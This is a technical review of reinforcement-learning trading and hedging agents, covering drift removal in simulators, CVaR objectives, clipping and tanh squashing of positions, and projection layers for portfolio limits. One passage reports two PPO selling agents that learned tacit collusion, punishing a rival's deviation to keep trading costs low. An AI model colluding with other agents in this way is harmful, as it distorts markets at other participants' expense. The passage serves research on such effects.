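$$H_t - \gamma_t^- \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q\left[H_T \mid \text{information at } t\right] \;\le\; H_t + \gamma_t^+$$

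Here $H_t$ is the current mid-price, and $\gamma_t^-$ and $\gamma_t^+$ are the costs of selling and buying a small amount. They call probabilities that satisfy this condition a near-martingale measure. In the example with a 1-dollar cost, the weight on a rise falls only to 55 per cent, which leaves an average gain of 1 dollar, just enough to cover the cost.

The earlier paper shows that the result still holds if costs rise or position limits tighten by any amount, since neither change can make an unprofitable bet profitable. It therefore recommends calculating the weights with costs slightly below the real ones, to leave a margin for numerical error.

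The method fails if the simulator allows a riskless profit, for example through inconsistent option prices. No speculative strategy is then best, because doubling the position always doubles the profit. Buehler and colleagues avoid this by generating option prices in a form that rules out such inconsistencies.

The method also relies on step 2 finding something close to the best strategy. If the trained strategy's average of $e^{-G}$ is 1 per cent above the lowest possible value, an agent can still gain at most $\log(1.01)/\lambda$ by speculating, after allowing for risk. That is about 20 cents when $\lambda = 0.05$.

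### Two experiments

For their first test, Buehler and colleagues fitted a vector autoregression to data on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large eurozone companies. This model predicts each day's index return and option volatilities from those of the two previous days and adds random noise. They used it to generate 100,000 30-day paths, with prices for calls and puts at three maturities and at strikes from 85 to 115 per cent of the index. They set the proportional trading cost at 0.001.

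Before reweighting, many options had average payoffs that differed from their prices by more than the trading cost. After reweighting, the differences fell within the cost on paths not used for training. New speculative agents, trained with a trading cost of 0.002, found profitable trades on the original paths, but their gains on the reweighted paths clustered tightly around zero. Doubling the cost from the original 0.001 made this test easier to pass, but the average payoffs also suggest that reweighting removed the profitable trades.

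The second test used a generative network as the simulator. The bank had sold a digital call, which pays a fixed amount if the price ends above the strike and nothing otherwise. The agents could trade the underlying asset and two ordinary calls. Buehler and colleagues trained one agent on the original paths and another on the reweighted paths, which have no drift, then evaluated both on the original paths. The agent trained without drift had less extreme gains and losses. When the researchers subtracted the speculative strategy from the other agent's trades, the two agents' distributions of gains and losses matched, as the equation predicts.

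They then froze both policies and changed the path weights to hurt the original policy, by a relative entropy of 0.05 and then 0.5. For a normal distribution, this is like moving the mean by about a third of a standard deviation and then by a full one. Even the smaller change made the original agent's results significantly worse. The results of the agent trained without drift hardly changed.

Because the policies were frozen, this is good evidence that the original agent's profit depended on the simulator's drift. It is weaker evidence of general robustness, because the researchers chose changes that would hurt a bet on the drift, and the second agent had made no such bet.

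### Choosing a stricter risk measure

Another remedy leaves the drift in place and changes the agent's objective. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained agents to minimise CVaR at eight confidence levels. At the 1 per cent level, CVaR averages the worst 99 per cent of outcomes. This is close to the ordinary average, so large gains can offset large losses.

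The confidence level determines how large a bet's average profit must be, relative to its standard deviation, before the bet lowers the measured risk. For a strategy with normally distributed profits that starts from an empty portfolio, the average profit must exceed 0.03 standard deviations at the 1 per cent level, 0.35 at 20 per cent, 0.80 at 50 per cent and 2.06 at 95 per cent. A market that rises 15 per cent a year with 20 per cent volatility yields an average profit of about 0.38 standard deviations over three months, which is enough to lower the measured risk at the 20 per cent level but far too little at 95 per cent.

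François and colleagues simulated prices with a GARCH model, in which large price movements raise later volatility. They fitted it to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020, which gave a drift of 0.06 per cent a day, or about 15 per cent a year. The agent had sold a three-month call for 3.16 dollars on an asset priced at 100 and could adjust its hedge daily. To isolate any speculation, the researchers subtracted the delta hedge from the agent's position and treated the remainder as a separate strategy. They count that strategy as a statistical arbitrage if its CVaR is negative, a stricter definition than positive expected profit. They tested the strategy on 100,000 new paths.

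| CVaR level | Outcomes averaged | CVaR of the difference | Average profit of the difference (dollars) | Rank correlation with delta hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | worst 99% | −1.31 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 20% | worst 80% | −0.81 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 50% | worst 50% | 0.07 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 85% | worst 15% | 1.21 | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| 95% | worst 5% | 2.12 | −0.37 | 0.97 |

At 50 per cent and below, the agent largely stopped hedging. Its positions bore almost no relation to the delta hedge, and the difference between the two produced high average profits but risked extreme losses. At 85 per cent and above, the agent followed the delta hedge closely and still achieved a lower CVaR than delta hedging.

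All these agents had a hard constraint in the network's last layer, which limited the number of shares so that the agent could not borrow more than 100 dollars. The nearly identical profits at the five lowest levels suggest that those agents bought as many shares as the limit allowed. The constraint kept borrowing within the limit but did not stop the policy from failing as a hedge.

At the 50 per cent level, Horikawa and Nakagawa's agent instead stayed close to the delta hedge, even when the drift reached 20 per cent a year. The difference probably comes from the simulated markets. Delta hedging removes most of the risk when volatility is constant, so any bet noticeably raises the total. With GARCH volatility, considerable risk remains after hedging, and a moderate bet adds less to the total. GARCH markets also have calm periods, when the agent can earn the same drift with less risk. A confidence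 level that prevents speculation in one simulator may therefore be too low in another.

François and colleagues also suggest that drift removal might be insufficient, because the speculation at the 50 per cent level did not meet their formal definition of statistical arbitrage. This objection seems to rest on the difference in definitions, since Buehler and colleagues' method removes every strategy with a positive expected profit after costs, which would include one that earns 1.37 dollars on average. François and colleagues did not test whether drift removal is sufficient, because they did not retrain their agents on reweighted paths.

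In the later paper *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) let the agent trade an option as well as the underlying index. They added a soft constraint against doubling strategies, in which an agent keeps raising its stake to recover earlier losses. The constraint is a penalty proportional to the probability that the hedge ever falls short by more than its initial value. They chose a penalty weight that kept this probability below 0.025 per cent in simulation.

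They then repeated their test for speculation at five levels of trading cost. Under 95 per cent CVaR, the difference between the agent's strategy and a conventional hedge had positive risk at every level, so it was not a statistical arbitrage. They report the same result for a score based on squared losses, but that score can never be negative, so the test could not have found a statistical arbitrage with it.

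Their agent also accounts for the variance risk premium, the extra that option buyers tend to pay for protection against volatility. The researchers present this as an advantage, but Colombi and colleagues argue that anyone who trains an agent in such a simulator must check whether it is earning the premium instead of hedging. In Colombi and colleagues' drift-free simulator, the agent can improve its score only by reducing variance and costs.

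A high CVaR level raises the size of the simulator error needed to make a bet worthwhile, but it does not correct the error. If a simulator underprices an option so badly that buying it earns an average profit of three standard deviations, an agent trained at the 95 per cent level will still buy it. Using CVaR also assumes that the simulator's worst outcomes are realistic.

### Errors that remain without drift

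Drift removal assumes the bank wants no profit from expected price movements. That is reasonable for a hedging desk, but removing the drift discards real premiums along with false ones. It also assumes the rest of the simulator is sound.

Volatility is the most important example. A three-month call on a 100-dollar share with a strike of 100 is worth about 4 dollars if volatility is 20 per cent and about 6 if it is 30 per cent. A bank that trains its agent in a simulator with 20 per cent volatility and charges 4 dollars for the call will lose about 2 dollars on average if the real market's volatility is 30 per cent, even if neither the simulator nor the market has any drift.

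When the agent can trade options, removing the drift may change the simulated volatility. Buehler and colleagues' earlier paper gives an example in which option prices imply a volatility of 20 per cent but the simulated share has a volatility of 15 per cent. Selling options and hedging them with the share is then profitable on average. To remove this profit, the method gives more weight to turbulent paths until the share's volatility matches the volatility implied by the option prices. If those prices contained a real premium, the agent trains in a market more volatile than the real one.

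Reweighting also cannot add events that the simulator never produced. If no simulated path contains a one-day fall of 10 per cent, the agent will not learn to hedge against one. Missing liquidity causes a similar problem. Higher real costs will not make speculation profitable again, but an agent trained with costs that are too low will adjust its hedge too often.

Wiese and Murray (2022), in *Risk-Neutral Market Simulation*, build the simulator without drift from the start and keep it as close as possible to the historical data in relative entropy. This makes the separate speculative agent unnecessary but does not address the other errors. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) sets the drift to zero and trains the agent in a simulator that treats volatility as uncertain.

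More recent work trains agents against a range of possible errors. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, found that small changes to the distribution of simulated paths could severely damage standard deep hedges. They trained new agents on paths altered to make the hedge perform badly, and these agents did better on new data and when the market model was wrong. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) sets separate limits on changes to the probabilities of paths and changes to the paths themselves. Changing the paths can introduce price movements that the original simulator lacked, but only within the limit the researcher has set.

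## How do clipping and squashing functions cap a position?

The last layer of the network in François and colleagues' hedging agents prevented them from borrowing more than 100 dollars. The simplest layer of this kind caps a single position. A network's raw output $z$ can be any number, so a firm with a position limit $L$ needs a rule that turns every $z$ into a position $a$ between $-L$ and $L$.

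Clipping cuts off whatever lies beyond the limit, while squashing bends the whole scale:

$$a = \max(-L,\ \min(L,\ z)) \qquad\text{or}\qquad a = L\tanh(z)$$

The function tanh is steep around zero and flattens towards −1 and 1. With $L = 1$, the two rules give these positions:

| Raw output $z$ | Clipped position | Squashed position | Slope of tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.786 |
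| 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.964 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

Clipping and squashing are both hard constraints. Clipping changes only positions beyond the limit, setting them to exactly the limit. Squashing shrinks every position, so even very large ones only approach the limit.

Some agents use both squashing and clipping. Hanetho (2023), in *Commodities Trading through Deep Policy Gradient Methods*, trained one that passes its output through tanh, adds random noise so that the agent tries different positions, and clips the sum so that the position always stays between −1 and 1. In a backtest on natural gas futures, Hanetho's agents had a Sharpe ratio 83 per cent higher than buying and holding, but their profits relied on the backtest's assumptions of no slippage and no market impact.

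### Matching the probability to the trade

Algorithms such as PPO must compute how probable each action was. The network usually outputs a mean $\mu$, and the program draws $z$ from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation $\sigma$.

Squashing changes the probability density because it packs a range of raw outputs into a narrower range of positions. Near $z = 2$, with $L = 1$, an interval 0.01 wide shrinks to about 0.0007, so the density there becomes 14 times as high. The exact correction subtracts the logarithm of the slope:

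$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \mathcal{N}(z;\mu,\sigma^2) - \log L - \log\left(1-\tanh^2 z\right)$$

When $z$ is large, a computer rounds $1-\tanh^2 z$ to zero, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. To avoid this, *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater robot, includes a small constant in the correction.

PPO can often skip the correction because the squashing function's slope is the same under the old and new policies, so it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) store each raw $z$ and compute PPO's ratios directly from the normal distribution.

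The correction does matter when an algorithm rewards randomness for its own sake, as SAC does and as PPO does when developers add an entropy bonus. If the raw outputs have a mean of zero and $\sigma = 1$, about 14 per cent of squashed positions exceed 90 per cent of the limit. With $\sigma = 5$, 77 per cent do, and the policy is almost choosing at random between fully long and fully short. An uncorrected bonus would reward this change because the raw outputs have become more random, while a corrected one would penalise it because the positions have become less random.

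Clipping makes a different mistake possible. Take a limit of 1, a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. About 31 per cent of raw outputs exceed 1, and the agent trades exactly 1 each time. A policy-gradient update moves the mean in proportion to the action's advantage times

$$\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

Averaged over the outputs above 1, this factor is 2.85. If the program replaces each of them with 1 before evaluating the normal density, the factor is only 1.25. The agent then reacts less than half as strongly as it should to profits and losses at the limit, because the program uses the density at exactly 1 instead of the probability of drawing anything above 1. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) warns that using the clipped action in the update causes significant bias. Hanetho uses the same symbol for the sampled and the clipped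 position, so someone else programming the method could easily make this error.

The simplest remedy is to treat clipping as part of the environment. If the agent outputs 1.4, the program records 1.4 as the action, along with the probability of that output. The environment then clips the action to 1, executes it, and returns the reward for 1.

In an environment that always clips, a position of 1.4 is worth exactly what 1 is worth, so the average update is correct when it pairs the raw action's probability with the clipped action's value. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), which trains a skateboarding robot, argues that this pairing is also biased because the probability and the value belong to different actions, but that would be right only if 1.4 had a value of its own. The mean can still drift further and further past the limit, as the paper also warns, because a raw output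 of 14 earns the same reward as 1.4.

Keeping the raw probability adds noise, because raw outputs of 1.1 and 1.5 lead to the same trade and profit but have factors of 1.9 and 4.4. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) removes this difference by using the total probability of exceeding the limit, which gives both outputs a factor of 2.85. Fujita and Maeda prove that their estimator is unbiased and varies less than the usual one. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) derives the full distribution of the clipped output, which has an ordinary density inside the limits and a lump of probability at each limit.

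### Saturation

Once training has pushed an agent's position close to the limit, the agent is slow to learn to move away from it. At $z = 2$ the squashed position is 0.964 of the limit and the slope is 0.071, so a small change in $z$ moves the position only 7 per cent as much as it would at $z = 0$.

Suppose a position of 0.5 would now be better, each extra unit of position lowers the reward by one unit, and each update moves $z$ by 0.1 times the gradient. Starting from $z = 2$, the agent needs about 70 updates to reach a position of 0.5. Starting from $z = 3$, it needs more than 500, although its starting position is only 3 per cent larger. If the updates changed the position directly, five would be enough from either start.

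This arithmetic applies most directly to algorithms such as SAC, which pass the gradient through tanh. PPO does not, but saturation slows its learning too. Raw outputs of −0.2 and 0.2 produce positions 0.395 apart, whereas 1.8 and 2.2 produce positions only 0.029 apart. Near the limit, PPO is therefore comparing almost identical trades, and price noise can easily hide the difference in profit. Optimisers such as Adam reduce the slowdown by enlarging gradients that are consistently small, but they cannot recover a difference that noise has hidden.

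*A Unified Dynamics Framework* prefers tanh to clipping because a clipped output has zero slope beyond the limit. With PPO, learning to reduce the position depends on how often the noise brings the output back inside the limit. If the limit is 1, the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.2, about 16 per cent of samples fall below the limit and can show the agent that a smaller position earns more reward. If the mean drifts to 1.6, only about 0.14 per cent of samples fall below the limit.

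Saturation also makes simulator exploitation harder to undo. In the earlier example without market impact, the agent earned most by taking the largest position allowed. If its developers fix the simulator and continue training the same network, the network starts on the flat part of the curve and may keep trading at full size for a long time, a problem they can avoid by training a new network.

A developer can watch for saturation by counting positions near the cap. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) counts a squashed action as near its bound when $|\tanh z|$ is at least 0.9, or equivalently when $|z|$ is at least 1.47. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) found that 46.4 per cent of a trained SAC policy's raw outputs lay where the slope was below 0.05, meaning the actions were above 97 per cent of the maximum. Saturation can evidently be widespread in a policy that performs stably. It is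 less clear whether saturation harmed that policy, because in some tasks the best action is close to the limit.

### Bounded distributions

The program can also draw the action from a distribution that has no values outside the limits, such as one based on the beta distribution, which covers only the interval from 0 to 1. The network outputs the beta distribution's two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the program draws $x$ and sets $a = L(2x-1)$. Every permitted position is equally likely when $\alpha = \beta = 1$, and positions cluster around zero when $\alpha = \beta = 10$.

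*Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021) combines PPO with the Beta distribution. Samples never fall outside the limits, so the program doesn't need to clip them and always executes the action it records.

The drawback, as *Trajectory Planning* notes, is that a beta policy must become nearly deterministic when the best position is close to the limit. With $\alpha = 99$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, the average position is 98 per cent of the limit and the standard deviation is only 2 per cent of it, so the agent hardly tries other positions. A clipped normal policy with a mean at the limit and a standard deviation of 0.4 takes the full position half the time and still goes below 60 per cent of it in about one trade in six. A beta policy is therefore better suited to an agent whose best positions are moderate than to one that should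 often trade at full size.

### Limits that move with the agent's holdings

Many limits on a trade depend on what the agent already owns. Suppose an agent holds 80 contracts, may hold at most 100 in either direction and may trade at most 50 at once. It can buy up to 20 or sell up to 50, so the feasible interval runs from −50 to 20. Squashing can fill whatever interval is feasible at that moment:

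$$v = m + d\,\tanh(z)$$

Here $v$ is the trade, $m$ is the middle of the interval and $d$ is half its width. In the example $m = -15$ and $d = 35$, and every $z$ produces a permitted trade. The density correction uses $\log d$ in place of $\log L$. This term still cancels in PPO's ratio, because $d$ depends on the state and is the same for the old and new policies.

As a side effect, an output of $z = 0$ sells 15 contracts, and the agent must output 0.458 to leave its position unchanged. That value changes with the agent's holdings, so the network has to learn it. If the network learns it badly, the agent will make small, pointless trades that incur transaction costs.

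Koulouris and Campajola used this construction for two PPO agents that each had to sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods. In the last period an agent must sell whatever it has left, so the interval contains only one value and the program makes the trade without using the policy. The policy update excludes this forced trade because the agent did not choose it, but the trade's reward still counts towards the earlier choices that left the agent with those units.

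Every agent sold its full inventory on time. In all ten trained pairs, both agents had lower trading costs than in the competitive equilibrium, where neither seller can gain by changing only its own plan. They sold more slowly at first, so each caused the other less market impact. The researchers then forced one agent to make the first trade of a plan that would have been profitable if its rival had not responded. The rival sold faster in the following periods and pushed the price down. In all 10,000 paired tests, this response cost the deviating agent more than it could have gained by deviating.

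The feasible intervals limited how much each agent sold but did not affect this collusive behavior. The low costs also depended on a rival that had learned the same restraint, and a real market may not have one. Koulouris and Campajola set random price movements almost to zero, so it is unclear whether the agents could detect and punish each other in a noisy market.

Such an interval works when the limits on one asset do not depend on other trades chosen at the same time. A cap on a sector's total weight makes the limit on each trade in that sector depend on the others, so enforcing it requires a further step, such as a projection layer.

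### PPO against a known optimum

Researchers can measure how a bounding method affects learning if they already know the best policy. Brini and Tantari (2023), in *Deep reinforcement trading with predictable returns*, built a simulated market where part of an asset's return is predictable and trading costs grow with the square of the trade. An exact formula gives the best holding $h_t$:

$$h_t = (1-k)\,h_{t-1} + k\,h_t^{\text{aim}}$$

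Each day the trader moves a fixed fraction $k$ of the way towards a target holding. If $k$ is 0.2, a trader with no shares and a steady target of 1,000 buys 200 on the first day and 160 on the second. Higher costs make $k$ smaller.

To set limits on the agent's trades, Brini and Tantari ran this benchmark's formula for a while before training and took the 0.1 and 99.9 per cent quantiles of its trades, as Brini explains in *Reinforcement learning for sequential decision-making*. They passed the actor's output through tanh and then scaled it to fill the range between those limits. PPO agents came close to the benchmark on average, but their profits varied more than those of DQN agents, which chose from a short list of fixed trade sizes.

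In a study of PPO, Brini and co-authors compared ways of bounding and rescaling the action, again in a market with a closed-form optimum. Agents converged faster in sample with clipping. They converged to the optimal solution without bias only when the rescaled actions matched the actual range of possible trades.

Suppose the best trades lie between −5,000 and 5,000 shares. An agent limited to 1,000 shares can never make the larger ones, however long it trains. If the range instead extends to a million, every useful trade corresponds to a raw output between −0.005 and 0.005, so small errors in the network's output change the trade size a lot. If exploration noise produces an output of 0.3, the agent trades about 290,000 shares, which under quadratic costs is more than 3,000 times as expensive as the largest useful trade.

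The range that helps an agent learn therefore differs from a risk limit, which may be much wider. A firm can scale the agent's output to the useful range and then clip the resulting position to the risk limit. The useful range is harder to find outside these experiments, because no formula gives the best trades in a real market. If a developer estimates those trades in a simulator, the simulator's errors will affect the range. For example, a simulator that omits market impact will probably make the range too wide.

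The choice of range can also affect how an agent compares with the formula. Brini and Tantari found that PPO did better than the formula when volatility was clustered. The formula is no longer optimal in that case and overreacts to extreme returns. But the quantiles they used for the range exclude the most extreme 0.2 per cent of the formula's trades, so the cap itself may explain some of PPO's advantage.

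The finding that clipping speeds up learning does not hold for every algorithm. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) tested policies whose network takes random numbers as an input and turns them directly into actions. Without tanh, training often failed when there were many random inputs, because clipping cut off so many of the actions. The two results are compatible, since clipping does not distort anything while most raw outputs stay inside the limits but leaves little to learn from once most fall outside. Faster convergence on the training data also does not show that clipped agents do better on new prices.

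Developers should also check position sizes again after training. Many researchers switch off the exploration noise when they test a policy, as Brini does in the thesis. If the program squashes the output after adding noise, removing the noise makes the typical position larger. For example, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 before squashing, the average position is 0.55 of the limit during training and 0.76 without noise. Koulouris and Campajola largely avoid this jump by reducing the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.018 during training.

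### The same size at a different risk

A cap holds when the agent trades, and prices can break it afterwards. Hanetho measures a position as a weight $a$, a fraction of the account's value. If the price then changes by a fraction $y$, the weight becomes

$$a' = \frac{a\,(1+y)}{1+a\,y}$$

If an agent holds the largest permitted short position, −1, and the price rises by 10 per cent, its weight becomes −1.22. The agent is then over the limit without having placed an order, and it will stay over the limit until it next trades. A program can also exceed the cap if it rescales positions after capping them, as some volatility-scaled designs do.

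The risk of a position held at its cap still changes with the market's volatility. A million dollars in an asset with a daily volatility of 1 per cent typically gains or loses about 10,000 dollars a day. If volatility rises to 4 per cent, the same position gains or loses about 40,000 dollars a day, because neither clipping nor tanh reduces the position. A firm that wants one fixed cap to keep the typical daily loss near 10,000 dollars in both markets must set it at 250,000 dollars, which is a quarter of what it could safely hold when the market is calm.

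## How do projection layers replace a forbidden trade with a permitted one?

A projection layer enforces limits that several positions share by choosing all the positions together. It takes the network's raw action $a$, a list of proposed portfolio weights, and finds the permitted list $x$ that lies closest to it:

$$\min_x\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Cx \le b$$

Each row of $C$ and the matching entry in $b$ define one limit. Winkel, Strauß and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Policy Optimization for Constrained Allocation Tasks*, give the example of an investor who may put at most 30 per cent of a portfolio into one industry. The row for that limit has a 1 for every company in the industry and a 0 for every other company, and the matching entry in $b$ is 0.3.

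Suppose the network proposes weights of 0.9 and 0.6 in two assets, but the total may not exceed 1. The excess is 0.5. The layer takes half of it from each asset and executes (0.65, 0.35). When a single limit $c^\top x \le b$ binds, the general formula is

$$x = a - \max\left(0,\ \frac{c^\top a - b}{c^\top c}\right)c$$

Here $c = (1, 1)$, so the fraction is 0.5/2, or 0.25.

Dividing both weights by 1.5 would also satisfy the limit, giving (0.6, 0.4). Proportional scaling keeps the ratio between the assets, whereas projection subtracts the same amount from each and so shrinks small positions by a larger proportion. Projection turns (1.2, 0.1) into (1.05, −0.05), which includes a short position that was not in the network's output. If a further limit forbids short sales, the result is (1, 0) and the small holding disappears.

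Projection can also increase a holding beyond what the agent proposed. Suppose the agent proposes weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25 for four shares, where the first two belong to an industry with a 30 per cent cap and the account must stay fully invested. The nearest permitted portfolio is 0.2, 0.1, 0.35 and 0.35. The layer raises the last two holdings by 40 per cent only because the money taken out of the first two must be reinvested.

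For a single trade with an upper and a lower limit, projection is the same as clipping. *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), which trains an agent to carry out large orders, caps the shares traded per step and clips each trade to the feasible range. It also makes the agent finish the order in the last step. Rules like these can conflict. If 700 shares remain at the last step and the cap is 100, no trade satisfies both rules, and the developer has to decide which rule to relax.

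### The nearest trade and the best trade

Ordinary distance counts a change of 0.1 in a holding the same whether the asset is calm or volatile. Suppose an investor weighs expected return against variance and, without any limit, would ideally hold 0.9 in an asset with 10 per cent volatility and 0.6 in an uncorrelated asset with 40 per cent volatility. If the total may not exceed 1, the best permitted portfolio is about (0.43, 0.57). The nearest permitted portfolio by ordinary distance is (0.65, 0.35), and its loss in the investor's objective, relative to the unconstrained ideal, is about 4.5 times as large.

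*Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) makes the general objection that the smallest correction ignores long-term performance. An alternative is to choose the permitted action with the highest estimated value, but that is usually a hard optimisation problem with many local peaks. The objection is strongest when a firm adds a projection to a policy that has already been trained. A network trained with the layer in place can learn to propose (0.43, 0.57) itself, provided the layer does not prevent learning.

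### What the network can learn through the layer

Some algorithms train the network by passing gradients back through the projection. The layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the executed weights respond to small changes in the raw ones, is the identity inside the permitted set, because the layer changes nothing there. Once the limit on the total binds, it becomes

$$J = I - \frac{cc^\top}{c^\top c} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

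Raising the first raw weight by 0.02 raises the first executed weight by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01. Raising both raw weights equally changes neither executed weight. The direction (1, 1) points straight out of the permitted set, so the layer removes any movement along it and $J$ maps it to zero.

This is harmless while the agent should be fully invested. But suppose the market turns and the agent would do better holding less of both assets, so that the gradient with respect to the executed weights is (−2, −1). Multiplying by $J$ gives (−0.5, 0.5), so the network learns to move money from the first asset to the second and gets no signal to reduce the total. If two independent limits bind on two assets, the Jacobian is zero and the gradient vanishes.

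Algorithms that do not differentiate through the layer have a related problem. The raw actions (0.7, 0.4), (0.9, 0.6) and (1.4, 1.1) all become (0.65, 0.35) and earn the same reward, so the algorithm cannot learn from the data that the first is nearly permitted and the last is far from it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. It compares a design that treats the projection as part of the environment with one that builds it into the policy and differentiates through it.

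In principle, the best achievable return is the same whether the projection is built into the policy or left in the environment. For A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that samples its actions and estimates only the value of each state, Markgraf and colleagues prove that even the training updates are identical. They did not analyse PPO, but the argument probably carries over if the program keeps the probability of the raw action. The two designs do differ for algorithms, such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action instead of a distribution. Building the projection into the policy then always removes part of the gradient. Leaving it in the environment makes the critic's estimate flat beyond the limit, although errors in the critic can accidentally restore some slope.

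The experiments covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy management. With TD3, the environment design did clearly better in all but the pendulum task, and several runs of the policy design failed to converge. Adding a penalty for the squared distance between raw and executed actions helped in most cases. With a weight of 1, the penalty would be 0.125 for (0.9, 0.6) and only 0.005 for (0.7, 0.4), so the agent can again tell them apart. With such corrections, the policy design matched or beat the environment design, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. There seems little reason to accept the extra computing time for a trading agent trained with PPO.

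Xue and Ye (2025), in *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization*, object that projection introduces discontinuities. However, projection onto a convex set is continuous, and only its slope changes abruptly. Xue and Ye also use projection themselves for optional caps on single shares.

### OptLayer and learned safety layers

Much of this design comes from robotics. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) put a projection at the end of a neural network to keep a robot arm from hitting obstacles or itself. The layer enforced 36 joint limits and 20 collision constraints, and added about 4 milliseconds to each step.

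Pham and colleagues compared four ways of training in simulation. Without the layer, the arm reached an average reward of 700 after 5,350 episodes but never learned to avoid collisions. With the layer, it never collided. It took 4,950 episodes to reach the same reward when it learned from the raw proposals, and never reached it when it learned only from the corrected actions. The fastest method took 3,250 episodes and updated the network first on its raw proposals, with a penalty for violations, and then on the corrected actions.

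The failure with corrected actions resembles the clipping error described earlier. Pham and colleagues suspect that the corrected actions were too far from the ones the network had proposed. (Winkel and colleagues avoid correction altogether and sample permitted portfolios directly, a method that belongs with simplex parameterisations.)

OptLayer needs a formula for every limit. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned the limits from data instead. For each quantity $\bar c$ that must stay below a bound, such as a temperature, they trained a small network $g$ to predict how an action would change it:

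$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

Because the prediction is linear in the action, the one-limit formula above gives the correction immediately. The layer produced no violations in ten training runs on each of four simulated tasks, while penalties in the reward failed to prevent them. Dalal and colleagues also found that a more accurate $g$ did not always make the layer safer. Safety depended on having varied actions in the training data, which a trading firm's records of one cautious strategy may lack.

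The assumption that an action largely determines what happens next suited the physical systems used as tasks, but it fits trading badly. Although it holds for a portfolio's leverage, a model built on it can predict only an average loss when the limit is on an outcome such as drawdown.

They also assume that at most one limit binds at a time. If the earlier example also caps the first asset at 0.5, the correct projection of (0.9, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). The shortcut applies only the larger correction, the one for the new cap, and returns (0.5, 0.6), whose total of 1.1 exceeds the limit of 1.

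### Limits that depend on an estimate

A projection can enforce a volatility limit only through an estimate. If $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance matrix of returns, a cap of 15 per cent requires

$$\sqrt{x^\top\hat\Sigma\,x} \le 0.15$$

The permitted set is now an ellipsoid, so the linear formula no longer applies. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) approximates the projection with a chain of network blocks and bounds the distance between the result and the exact projection. This bound does not account for errors in the estimate $\hat\Sigma$.

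An account might be split equally between two assets that each have 20 per cent volatility, with portfolio volatility capped at 15 per cent. If the layer estimates the correlation between the assets as zero, it calculates a portfolio volatility of 14.1 per cent and leaves the weights alone. If the correlation is actually 0.9, the portfolio's volatility is 19.5 per cent, and a layer with the correct estimate would have cut each weight to 0.385 and kept the rest in cash.

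With two assets, sampling error alone would rarely cause so large a mistake, because a correlation near zero, estimated from 252 daily returns (about a year), has a standard error of only 0.06. A change in the market is more dangerous. If the correlation jumps from zero to 0.9, most of the 252-day window still predates the jump, and the estimate takes about 35 trading days to reach 0.125, the level at which the cap starts to bind. During those seven weeks, the layer lets through a portfolio with 19.5 per cent volatility.

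Sampling error matters more with many assets, because an optimiser can find the combination whose risk the estimate understates most. The extreme case is the portfolio with the lowest estimated volatility. If returns are independent and normal, its true volatility is roughly $1/(1-N/T)$ times the estimate, where $N$ is the number of assets and $T$ the number of days. With 252 days, the true volatility is 4 per cent above the estimate for 9 assets and 66 per cent above it for 100. A volatility cap therefore gives an agent a new error to exploit without breaching the cap as written.

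Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi (2026), in *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty*, built a more elaborate estimated limit for a PPO agent that divides money among nine American sector funds and cash. A language model scores each day's news for signs of stress, and a formula turns the scores into a set of possible bad returns. The worst loss in that set for a portfolio $w$ is

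$$L(w) = -w^\top m + \rho\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\,w}$$

Here $m$ is the centre of the set and $\Sigma$ is a 252-day covariance estimate. Bad news lowers $m$ and widens $\Sigma$. The program chooses $\rho$ from past errors so that the set should contain the next day's returns about 90 per cent of the time. If $L(w)$ exceeds a budget, a projection finds a nearby portfolio that stays within the budget, a 25 per cent cap on estimated volatility and a turnover limit. Otherwise the agent's proposal goes through unchanged.

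Zarei and colleagues tested the agent on the years 2019 to 2023, training it each time on the four years before:

| Version | Average annual return | Average Sharpe ratio | Days over the loss budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without projection | 12.7% | 1.13 | 4.05% |
| Projection every day | 10.9% | 1.04 | 0.00% |
| Projection only when over budget | 11.7% | 1.09 | 0.00% |

Projecting only when necessary appears to preserve more of the return, although the data are too few to establish how much return it loses. The one-point gap between the first and last rows was not statistically significant ($p = 0.175$).

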